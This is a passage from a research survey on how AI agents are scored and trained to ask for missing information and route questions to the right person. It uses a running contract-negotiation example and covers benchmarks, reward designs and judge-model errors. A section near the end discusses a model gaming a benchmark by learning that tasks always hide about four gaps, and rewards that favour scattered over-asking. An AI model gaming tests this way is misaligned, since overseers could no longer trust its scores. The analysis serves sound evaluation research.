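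This agent would score higher on PeopleJoin's measures. If the purchasing manager counts as a contact, the agent wrote to three people, two of whom were among the three it needed, so precision and recall are both 67%. But it asked the purchasing manager about the letterhead and the address when it should have asked about the delivery date. The purchasing manager still counts as a correct contact because the measures are based only on whom the agent contacted.

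Under the simplified formula, joint F1 equals Ask-F1 multiplied by routing accuracy (4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7). It adds no new information, but it is a useful headline score because an agent must do well on both measures to score well on it. A developer needs the separate scores to find out what to fix. Sending the cap to counsel would double routing accuracy to 100% but leave Ask-F1 at 57%. Dropping the two needless tickets would raise Ask-F1 to 80% but leave routing accuracy at 50%.

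*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of three to five AI agents, each with private knowledge and rules about what it may share. Its Inquiry Alignment measure credits an agent for seeking missing information if it deliberately asks the appropriate expert through a channel that suits the information's sensitivity. In one scenario about layoffs, a manager fails by sending a policy question to finance when the expert is in human resources. The measure resembles joint recall with an added condition about privacy.

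*SOTOPIA-TOM* identifies the appropriate expert from a map of who knows about which subject. If such a map listed the sales representative under "last year's contract terms", the misdirected ticket could pass. An answer key for office work needs to record who decides each matter, and company rules show that better than a list of expertise.

### One message that covers three gaps

If the agent instead sends the purchasing manager one message asking for the payment term, the delivery date and the liability cap, existing tests would score it very differently.

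HiL-Bench's limit of one answer per question stops an agent from collecting everything with one broad request. *iPrefBench* uses a judge model (a language model that grades the agent's output) to split each message into single requests, one for each decision or value the user has to supply. A question that offers several options for one decision counts as one request. The judge then matches each request to the list of ask-only details.

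| Counting rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap per question, as in HiL-Bench | 1/3 | 1/1 | 50% |
| Split into single requests, as in *iPrefBench* | 3/3 | 3/3 | 100% |
| Split, and the owner must be right | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33% |

*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) goes further and rewards agents for bundling their questions. In one task, an agent receives visitors on someone's behalf and has to get certain details from the expected visitor. The agent scores 5 points for getting them all in one turn, 4 for two turns and 3 for three or more. It loses points if it asks a different visitor for those details, which is a simple test of routing.

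Putting several requests in one message helps a recipient who can answer all of them but burdens one who can't. A scorer can handle both cases by splitting the message into individual requests and checking whether each went to its owner. One ticket with three questions for counsel would get full marks, while the message to the purchasing manager gets credit only for the delivery date. Because splitting the requests hides how often the agent interrupted someone, counting the messages each person receives is also useful.

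None of these rules covers whether a question is well written. Ning and colleagues checked that separately, scoring whether each message was specific, whether the user could answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. All seven agents scored above 93%, so in their test the agents' main weakness was failing to ask. But a high score there doesn't show that an agent could write a clear ticket for counsel, who, unlike the phone's owner, would not already know what the task was.

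### Repeats, shared ownership and unequal gaps

HiL-Bench's formula is flawed because it can reward an agent for repeating a question. It counts any question that addresses a planted gap as relevant, even if the agent has already asked it. If the contract agent sent the finance lead the same ticket again, its precision would rise from 2/4 to 3/5 and its Ask-F1 from 57% to 63%. *iPrefBench* credits each detail only once, so under its rule precision would fall to 2/5 and F1 to 50%. Trinh and colleagues evidently saw the problem, because their training reward penalises questions about gaps the agent has already resolved.

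That penalty suits an office because it applies only after an answer has arrived, and reminding an owner who hasn't replied is part of the job. The simplest way to score reminders is to treat all messages on one ticket as one question and count the reminders separately.

A gap may also have more than one acceptable owner. If counsel's deputy can also set the cap, an answer key that names only counsel would mark a ticket sent to the deputy as misdirected. PeopleJoin has this limitation because it compares each agent with a single best set of people. EgoUseBench handles the same problem for outcomes by accepting any of several verified final states, and a routing key could likewise list every acceptable owner.

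The answer key has to distinguish cases where either person can decide from cases where both must approve. If counsel or the deputy may decide, only one ticket is needed. If company rules require approval from both counsel and a director, each approval is a separate gap with its own owner.

Gaps also differ in importance. HiL-Bench largely avoids this problem by planting only gaps that would make the result wrong or unusable. In other tasks, evaluators can weight each gap by the harm a wrong guess would do. In the contract example, the weights might be 10 for the liability cap, 3 for the payment term and 2 for the delivery date. The agent raised the cap and the payment term, worth 13 of the 15 points, so its weighted recall is 87%. But only the payment term reached its owner, so its weighted joint recall is 20%. Without weights, the figures were 67% and 33%. The weights make it much clearer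 that the agent's worst mistake was sending the cap to the wrong person.

The choice of weights can change which agent scores highest. When a task has an exact formula, a solver like the one in *From Questions to Decisions* can set them. For something without one, such as a liability clause, a company could ask the owners to sort gaps into two or three levels of harm before it sees any agent's results.

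How to weigh missed gaps against needless questions is also a judgement. Ning and colleagues added a step in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to identify its questions before starting a task. Its recall rose from 26% to 85%, while its precision fell from 60% to 43%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 36% to 57%, and the model fully completed 54% of tasks, up from 39%. But it also asked nearly six times as many questions, so a user who finds interruptions very annoying might prefer the version without this step.

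A standard variant of the formula makes this balance explicit by counting a missed gap four times as much as a needless question. It multiplies m by 4 and replaces each 2h with 5h. The contract agent's score then rises from 57% to 10 ÷ (10 + 2 + 4), or 63%. The change would lower the score of an agent that asked fewer questions and missed more gaps.

### Scoring a report when there is nobody to ask

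If a measure counts only questions, an agent that flags its assumptions scores the same as one that guesses silently. A test can instead compare the agent's written account of what is missing with an expected account.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) does this with 72 tasks in which access rules may hide some documents from the agent. In one task, the agent has to say whether a business transaction should go ahead. The documents it can see support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex it can't read reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. One of the visible documents mentions that restricted files are excluded.

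The expected gap report lists the missing item, the restricted area that holds it, and the conclusions it affects, which here include the recommendation and the summary of risks. The score measures how much the agent's report overlaps with the expected one on those three points. Because the answers are fixed labels, a program can compare the reports without a judge model.

These points correspond to parts of a ticket. The missing item is the question, the affected conclusions are why it matters, and the restricted area suggests where to ask. The area doesn't identify who has the authority to open it, so a version for routing would need a fourth point naming its owner.

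Tallam's results also show that tests need care with tasks that have no gaps, because an agent that never reports a gap still gets credit for them. A simple program that never reported anything missing had average gap-report scores of 0.125, 0.167 and 0.292 in the three groups of tasks. These scores equal the shares of tasks in which nothing was missing, where an empty report is correct.

Tallam catches this with a separate measure of how often an agent gives a complete-looking answer, with no correct gap report, when important evidence is missing. The silent program did so in 100% of the incomplete tasks, even though its answers scored between 0.58 and 0.67 for correctness.

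In *iPrefBench*, 42% of tasks have no gaps, meaning no detail that requires a question. Ning and colleagues add up all the requests and all the ask-only details across the test before dividing. A needless question in a task without gaps therefore lowers precision, while asking nothing there does not raise the score. The drawback is that tasks with many gaps affect the result more than tasks with one.

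### Who writes the answer key

Every measure so far depends on the answer key being right. In HiL-Bench, the annotators who planted the gaps also wrote several versions of the question an agent might ask about each one. Other people then reviewed each task in five or six rounds. For iPrefBench, coding agents drafted 188 tasks. Eight people reviewed them, two more carried out the revised tasks on the simulated phone, and 130 remained.

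Planting gaps gives the writer a starting list for the answer key, but the original task may already have had other gaps. HiL-Bench partly guards against this with trial runs in which the models receive all the listed answers. If the key lacked an important gap, the models would probably have failed more of these runs. This check can only reveal gaps that affect the automatic tests. A contract has no such tests, and a missing clause may not cause trouble for years.

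An incomplete answer key lowers the scores of the most thorough agents. Suppose the packaging supplier trades through two companies, and the contract agent sends a fifth ticket to ask which one will sign. If the key omits this gap, the ticket counts as needless and Ask-F1 falls from 57% to 50%. If the key included it, the score would be 67%.

To correct an incomplete key, people review the questions from every agent being compared, looking for real gaps that the key lacks. They add those gaps to the key and score every agent again. Reviewing only one agent's questions would bias the key toward the gaps that agent tends to notice.

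Some researchers exclude doubtful questions instead. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 HiL-Bench tasks to test a tool that asks people questions while they write a request for software. In the paper's example, the tool asks someone who has described a checkout page what should happen if a payment fails. The researchers excluded "reminder" questions before computing precision, so their Ask-F1 figures aren't comparable with HiL-Bench's.

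A key can also reflect one person's view of what is worth asking. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests how well assistants remember their users' preferences, uses a list written by each test item's author to check whether an agent asked everything it should. A second person who writes a list without seeing the first can reveal disagreements. EgoUseBench uses an independent coding agent in this way. The agent solves each task before seeing the proposed answers, then looks for acceptable answers that they left out. Two people later reviewed 40 of the tasks, and both accepted 36.

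The writer also has to know the organisation to key the routing correctly. The purchasing manager could list what the contract lacks but might assume the sales representative can confirm the cap. The finance lead and counsel should therefore confirm which decisions are theirs before anyone scores an agent against the key. The key should depend only on what the agent could have found out. If the staff directory names the sales representative as the contact for liability terms, the company needs to correct the directory before it blames the agent.

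### How judge models err

People rarely have time to check thousands of questions against an answer key, so most tests use a judge model. About 97% of the questions that HiL-Bench's judge accepted were valid, but it rejected about one in eleven valid questions. Trinh and colleagues consider rejecting a valid question more damaging than accepting an invalid one, and their judge also does it more often.

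The judge's small error rate adds up over a task. If an agent asked one perfect question about each of four gaps, and the judge had a 91% chance of accepting each, it would accept all four only 69% of the time. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision. To reduce this problem, the team looked for tasks where the judge accepted fewer than 80% of the valid questions, and added more phrasings until it accepted over 85%. An agent that phrases its questions unusually may still score lower than one that writes like the people who made the list.

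*iPrefBench* used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether the agent had asked for each required detail and to count unnecessary requests. People checked 100 runs and agreed with 95% of its decisions about required details and 94% of its counts. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and was one of the agents under test, so the scoring could have been biased in its favour. When Ning and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two judges agreed on 99% of the required details, so any bias in that part of the scoring was probably small.

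Two judges can still share a mistake, especially if they work from the same faulty answer key. *SOTOPIA-TOM* used GPT-5.2 to write its scenarios, check them and judge the conversations, although people also reviewed the scenarios. Two of the paper's authors checked the judge's decisions in 30 conversations and found that it was right 95% of the time. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the models and prompting methods in nearly the same order. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but not that the scenarios contain the gaps a real workplace would have.

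The simulated user can distort the score too. In *iPrefBench*, people found fault with three of 89 replies. In one of these, the simulated user volunteered a reservation time that the agent hadn't asked for, which could let an agent complete the task despite asking an incomplete question.

Routing should be easier to score reliably than content. Once a question has been matched to a gap, ordinary code can check the recipient against the owners listed in the answer key. A judge model without that list is a poor substitute. In CoworkerBench's television station example, judge models wrongly approved the agent's conduct.

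### When no complete list of gaps exists

Many real tasks have no complete key, because nobody can list in advance everything that a request for "a short report on our suppliers" leaves open. Reviewers can still measure precision by judging each question the agent asked, but recall is harder to measure because it depends on gaps that everyone may have missed.

A judge model can rate the whole conversation. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 for how an agent manages information gaps. A score of 3–5 means that a useful exchange took place but an important gap remained unmanaged. To score 9–10, the agent must either show that it had enough information or make its next step properly conditional on what it didn't know. An agent that already has enough information doesn't have to ask for more, so the scale doesn't reward needless questions.

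This method is weak because the judge has to notice the gaps itself. If the agent and the judge both read "the end of the quarter" as the calendar quarter, the agent gets a high rating for a contract with the wrong date. The ratings can be used to compare how agents handle visible gaps, but they are weak evidence that an agent found every gap.

Another option is to plant a few known gaps in a real task. An agent that raises eight of ten planted gaps has a recall of 80% on those gaps, regardless of how many others the task has. The result applies to the natural gaps only if the planted ones are about as hard to notice, so the planted gaps should include ambiguous phrases and contradictions as well as blanks.

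Two reviewers can also estimate how many gaps nobody has found, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds six gaps and another, working separately, finds five, with three in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's gaps, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all gaps. If five is about half, the total is about ten. Together the reviewers found eight, so they probably missed about two.

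If an agent raised four of those eight gaps, its recall would be 50% against the reviewers' list and about 40% against the estimated total, assuming it found neither of the other two. The estimated total is rough with numbers this small. It is too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious gaps, and too high if they look for different things because they have different specialities, such as finance and law. Reviewers with different specialities would still probably produce a better list.

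## Training experiments: learning when and what to ask

Prompting has not reliably gotten models to ask for missing information, so several research groups have tried training them to ask, using tasks where the researchers know in advance what information is missing. Almost all of this work involves a single respondent.

### From ranking questions to rewarding them

In 2018, Rao and Daumé trained a network to rank questions by their expected value, using posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The network did not decide whether to ask a question at all.

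In STaR-GATE, which Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model wrote its own questions and put them to simulated users. The researchers kept the conversations that made a good final response most likely, then trained the model on them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, point out that this approach scores each conversation as a whole, so a useless question in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the one that obtained the crucial fact.

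Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) judged individual clarifying questions by the answers they led to. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) says the method simulates users who mean different things by the same ambiguous request, and prefers the question whose answers best help the model work out what each user meant. ACT, another method from 2025, uses contrasting pairs of actions to teach a model to recognise ambiguity and ask about it. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that ACT needs relatively little data.

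Most newer experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely.

### A reward for finding planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on tasks from HiL-Bench. They trained one version on database tasks and another on software tasks, using 120 tasks to train each version and 30 to test it. Ask-F1 gives a model too little feedback to learn from directly, so they split it into smaller rewards. The model gains 0.3 for each question that targets a planted gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or asks again about something already resolved. At the end, it also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it found.

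Here is the reward for two possible attempts at a task with four gaps.

| | One precise question | Twenty scattered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant questions | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0 | 16 × −0.1 = −1.6 |
| Share of gaps found | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Total reward | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Ask-F1 | 40% | 33% |

The scattered questions earn a slightly higher reward, although the precise one gets a higher Ask-F1. On this task, each new gap the model hits adds 0.55 to the reward, so a question raises the reward on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting one. Trinh and colleagues made the penalty small to encourage the model to explore. A company would have to raise it to 0.55 if it wanted its agents to ask only when a question was more likely than not to be useful.

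The results are below. The middle column shows how the model trained on one kind of task did on the other.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Tasks passed, database | 11% | – | 24% |
| Tasks passed, software | 1% | – | 7% |

Trinh and colleagues give the transfer scores only as chart labels, which most naturally read as 30% and 12%. If so, nearly half of the improvement in Ask-F1 carried over to a kind of task the model had never trained on. Training on the same kind of task as the test improved both gap recall and question precision, so the model did not simply ask more questions.

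Training did not reward finishing a task, so the higher pass rates are good evidence that better questions help. But with 30 test tasks of each kind, the gains amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks passed.

The trained model still failed three-quarters of the database tasks. Some of those failures probably came after the model asked a good question, because it also has to use the reply correctly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) measures asking and answering after the reply separately in question answering, and identifies the latter as the remaining bottleneck.

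### Measuring how much a reply helps

HiL-Bench's reward requires people to list every gap by hand. Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, needs only the correct answer to each query and a label marking the query as ambiguous or clear.

Its training data includes questions about financial tables. One example is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", where the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user only repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

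To reward the more useful question, CIGAsk measures how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The method multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of 0.33. The reward is zero if the reply leaves the probability unchanged, and a misleading reply lowers the reward. When the researchers used the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, probably because the standard for a good question shifted as the model changed.

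This signal can only improve questions that the model already asks. A separate reward teaches it when to ask.

| | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns a reward for the quality of its final answer. The next table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the financial questions, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

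| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained to imitate examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer reward and gain signal | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer reward and ask-or-answer signal | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
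| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Rewarding good answers did not teach the model to ask, even though asking would have improved many of its answers. The ask-or-answer signal accounted for most of the increase in questions. It also roughly halved the rate at which questions failed. These failures often occurred because the model answered its own question without waiting for the user. Some agents in CoworkerBench similarly acted before getting a reply.

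The fully trained model asks too many questions for office use. Only 16% of the financial queries are ambiguous, so in 100 typical queries the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Most of its questions would be unnecessary. The result depends heavily on the starting model. The same training made Gemma-2 9B ask about 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones.

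Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be chance. The answer score was 0.736 without the ask-or-answer signal, 0.702 with the signal at a weight of 0.1, 0.795 at 0.3, and 0.703 at 0.5. A real effect would probably change more smoothly with the weight. The much larger changes in how often the model asked are more convincing.

The respondent's quality also affects how often the model learns to ask. Replacing GPT-4o as the respondent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made little difference, but with a 3-billion-parameter one, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight cases, the smallest respondent's reply matched the user's intended meaning once. As in Howard's theory, an unreliable reply is worth little, so a model trained with poor respondents gains less by asking. Training on real colleagues' replies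 could have the same effect if those replies are often vague or wrong.

### Which information matters and who can supply it

A precise question can still waste someone's time if the answer hardly matters or the person can't know it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both problems in software repair, then designed a reward based on their findings.

The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 real software problem reports three times, leaving out different kinds of information. Across 700 of these versions, a coding agent's success rate was 23.7%, down from 43.8% with the full reports. The researchers then fitted statistical models that predicted success from the kinds of information present. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each kind contributed across different combinations of the others.

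The table shows each kind's share of the estimated importance, next to how GPT-5 and the researchers' trained model, Clariti, divided their questions.

| Kind of information | Estimated importance | GPT-5's questions | Clariti's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as an error message | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to build the fix | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
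| Steps that reproduce the problem | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message helps most, perhaps because it often points to the faulty part of the program. The estimates are uncertain, so the exact order may be wrong, but they suggest that how often something is missing is a poor guide to its importance. For example, version details rank third, although they were missing from only 3% of the most incomplete reports.

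To study whether people could answer the questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. They compared answerable and unanswerable questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and found four differences, each fairly small on its own:

- Answerable questions ask for evidence the person can share, such as an error trace, and not for the order in which the program's internal components run.
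- They ask for an exact value, such as the Python version in use, and not for the "optimal version".
- They ask for something small, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault, and not for a description of the whole system.
- They ask for something the person can do or see, such as the output of a test, and not for a prediction about a redesign.

The same advice would improve a ticket. Counsel can choose between two figures for the liability cap more easily than they can explain the company's general approach to risk.

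Whether a question is answerable depends on who receives it. A customer who reports a fault can't say what order the internal components run in, but the engineer who wrote them can. A reward based only on what the customer knows trains a model to drop the question, when a model used in a company should send it to the engineer.

### Training on relevance and answerability

Clariti is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes one set of questions before a separate coding agent starts work. After initial training on 3,000 examples, it still asked for facts already in the report and relied on generic questions. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 more reports addressed both problems.

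Clariti's reward was the average of four scores, which measured whether its questions avoided facts already in the report, avoided being generic or overlapping, were answerable, and concerned important kinds of information. Rewarding the coding agent's success directly would have taken too much computation, because every set of questions would have needed a full repair attempt. A set that failed an early check earned nothing from the later ones. The check for facts already in the report came before answerability because questions about those facts are easy to answer and would otherwise score well on it.

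The test used 250 incomplete reports from different software projects, with simulated answers taken from the full reports.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| Clariti, after learning from examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Clariti, without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Clariti, without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
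| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed, full report | 41.6% | – |

Clariti's questions recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It beat GPT-5 by only three tasks, effectively a tie, but asked 41% fewer questions. In one case where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, Clariti asked none. It did worse than GPT-5 when spotting the missing information required a deep understanding of the code.

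Only 37% of Clariti's questions were answerable, about the same as GPT-5's, so a real user would still be unable to answer many of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent, because removing the answerability score eliminated most of the gain. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 34% of Clariti's questions were still answerable without the score, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions helped considerably more.

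### Stopping once a gap is clear

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued anyway. Models with extra training in long reasoning were worse at abstaining, relative to their ability to answer, than versions of the same models without it, so training can evidently weaken this skill as well as improve it.

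Their reward penalises the reasoning that follows the discovery:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 10. It earns 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and correctly abstains, 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains, and 0.13 if it continues to sentence 40 and then guesses.

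The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable tasks. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% according to the abstract and 17.5 percentage points according to the results section. The models' reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable tasks fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simple length penalty.

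Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention, and lowered accuracy on answerable tasks by only 2 points. Part of the gain therefore came simply from practising on tasks where a direct answer was sometimes wrong, unlike most ordinary training tasks.

This training does not teach a model to ask, because the judge counted "I don't know", a hedged reply and a clarifying question as equally good ways to abstain. The training could still help an agent that notices that information is missing but continues anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did on HiL-Bench.

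### From simulated users to real ones

M R and colleagues started with detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to question a simulated user who could see the full description, then write instructions for an image generator. The model's reward was the share of hidden details that its instructions recovered. The simulated users varied in patience, so the model had to ask its most valuable questions early. The researchers also tested the trained model with people.

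In 456 sessions, 76 people wrote their own requests and tried to reproduce a reference image. The trained model helped them get significantly closer to the image than the original model did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is the best evidence here that skills learned from simulated respondents carry over to people. However, a person looking at an image can answer almost any question about it immediately, whereas an information owner in an office can seldom answer questions so readily.

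### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much preparation they require and how demanding their tests were.

| Training experiment | Labels | Respondent in training | Compared with | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues (HiL-Bench) | Gaps and answers, written by people | Llama model with the list of gaps | Same model before training | 30 tasks of each kind, plus transfer between kinds |
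| Li and colleagues (CIGAsk) | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | GPT-4o, which knows the user's meaning | Prompts, imitation and partial rewards | 1,952 financial queries and two unfamiliar question sets |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues (Clariti) | Full reports and importance weights | None; a judge checks the full report | GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and partial rewards | 250 reports from other projects |
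| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Correct answers and whether each task is answerable | None | Rewards for accuracy alone or with a length penalty | 500 tasks from each of two familiar benchmarks |
| M R and colleagues | Full descriptions that a model splits into details | Simulated users with limited patience | Same model before training | 456 sessions with 76 people |

Handwritten gaps are the most expensive source of labels, but they are also the closest to what an office agent would meet partway through a task. Companies could get cheaper labels from finished work. For example, a signed contract is a complete version of an earlier request, so a program could remove the delivery date and check whether the agent asks for it. Removing the liability cap would be less suitable, because the final figure doesn't show who had the authority to choose it.

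Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, also generate labels automatically. A language model removes facts from existing exam-style questions and writes a checklist of what it removed. A model in training loses 2 points if it answers too early and 0.8 if it asks about something not on the list. It gains 0.8 for asking about some of the listed items and 1 for all of them. Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy and better-targeted questions, including in subjects the model had not trained on. But the checklist contains only what the language model removed, so it misses any gap already in the original question.

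All the trained models are small by current standards, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The most capable models might gain less from this training, because they already ask better questions, or more, because they can make better use of the replies.

### Learning to ask or learning the test

A model could do well in several of these experiments by learning that researchers always hide something. For example, every HiL-Bench task has three to five gaps, so a model that learned to keep asking until it had found about four would improve its Ask-F1 without getting better at judging whether a task is missing information.

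The transfer between database and software tasks shows that the model did not only memorise database terms. Trinh and colleagues interpret it as evidence of a general skill, but both kinds of task use the same tool for asking, the same simulated respondent and the same rules for planting gaps, so a habit specific to HiL-Bench would also transfer.

HiL-Bench reports no test of the trained model on complete tasks, meaning those with no missing information. This would be easy to test because the benchmark already has a version of each task with all the answers supplied. Any question the model asked there about the planted gaps would be needless. Training on a mixture of complete and incomplete tasks would also help, since under the current reward the model never sees a task where it is best to ask no questions.

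Clariti's main test also used only incomplete reports. M R and colleagues varied the number of hidden details so that their model could not rely on asking a fixed number of questions, but they always hid at least one. Their test with people partly addresses the objection, because the participants chose what to leave out.

CIGAsk measures over-asking most directly, and its results are mixed. The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear financial queries. Li and colleagues also tested it on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on, and it asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% of those in NQ Open. They interpret these rates as restraint, but the NQ Open figure may partly reflect missed ambiguity. AmbigNQ, another of their datasets, draws on the same collection of questions as NQ Open, and its labels mark 79% of its questions as ambiguous.

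Tsvilodub and colleagues included answerable tasks in both training and testing. Their models lost little accuracy, which suggests that they did not start refusing everything. Zhao and colleagues track how often a model asks another question after it has all the missing facts, and how often it answers a clear request directly. Every training experiment should report figures like these, because over-asking is the most obvious way this training can go wrong.

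A single score can also penalize questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated household robot to ask or act over several days with the same person, and divides the robot's accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time and never asks scores 0.60, the same as one that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every other step. That may be a fair trade for choosing which cup to fetch, but for a liability clause it penalizes wrong guesses far too little.

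### No reward for choosing the right person

None of these training experiments rewards a model for choosing the right person, because each has at most one respondent. Suppose the contract agent from the scoring example were trained with HiL-Bench's reward. It raised two of the three gaps and sent two needless tickets, and its question about the liability cap went to the sales representative instead of counsel. Its reward would be 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 2/3, or 1.07. If a question counted as relevant only when it reached the gap's owner, the reward would be 0.3 − 0.3 + 1/3, or 0.33. This change would be simple to program, but the training tasks would need several respondents and a reliable list of who decides what.

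The closest existing experiments involve choosing among AI agents or software tools. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), a small language model learns by reinforcement to select software agents based on a query's subject. *Ask on Demand* (2026) trains the decision whether to ask another agent, but not the choice of which agent to ask. It picks the agent whose records best match the request.

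*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) rewards the choice of whom to consult. The reward is the average of the improvement in the answer's score after the consultation and the answer's final score. If a consultation raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, the choice earns (0.6 + 0.8)/2, or 0.7. This changed which agents the others consulted, but the paper reports no detected gain in accuracy.

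A reward of this kind also doesn't depend on whether the agent got its answer from someone with the authority to give it. If counsel happened to choose £250,000 again this year, an agent that took the figure from the sales representative would receive the same reward as one that waited for counsel's decision.

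## Methods for choosing the person who should answer

Most methods for choosing who should answer a question come from outside language-model research, because companies had to get questions to the right employee long before they had AI agents. An agent can look up the owner in a register, predict the owner from past cases, or use a model that has learned how reliable each person is. The liability cap in the packaging contract is a hard case for all of these methods, because the sales representative knows last year's figure but only counsel can set this year's.

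### Looking up the owner in a register

A code ownership file lists the people or teams responsible for each part of a program. An on-call rota lists who handles urgent problems at each hour. An approval matrix lists types of decision, often with spending limits, and the role that may approve each one. The approval matrix is the most useful of these for the contract because it records authority, not just knowledge or availability. If a row assigns liability terms to company counsel, the agent can send the ticket to the right person without any training.

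The agent usually also needs a staff directory to turn the role into a name, and either register can go out of date. If Helen Marsh has left the company, the agent can at least notice that she hasn't replied to the ticket. It is worse if she has moved to another department, because she may answer out of habit, and the agent would then record her figure as an authorised decision. To prevent this, the agent can ask the recipient in the ticket to confirm that the decision is still theirs. If nobody replies, the agent should try the deputy or the manager responsible for the role, rather than whoever knows most about the subject.

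A register can also be up to date but not cover the case at hand. In *Not My Bug!*, Guo and Zimmermann (2011) asked experienced Microsoft employees why bug reports for Windows Vista were reassigned. Unclear ownership was one of five main reasons in the 358 replies, because many parts of Windows lay between teams. In one case, a developer sent a report to a colleague, who forwarded it to a third person. That person returned it with the message "Dunno who gets this one, but it's not me". The colleague took another day to find a fourth person, who fixed the bug. A clause in the contract that limited penalties for late payment could raise a similar problem, since counsel and the finance lead might both consider it theirs. The register therefore needs a rule for overlaps, such as naming someone to settle ownership disputes.

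### Predicting the owner from past cases

When no register covers a question, past work may show who usually handles that kind of problem. Software projects keep unusually good records of this, because they store each bug report (a description of a fault) along with the name of whoever dealt with it. Anvik, Hiew and Murphy (2006), in *Who Should Fix This Bug?*, used these records to suggest a developer for each new report. Their system works in four steps:

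1. It turns the title and description of each old report into a list of word frequencies, leaving out common words such as "the".
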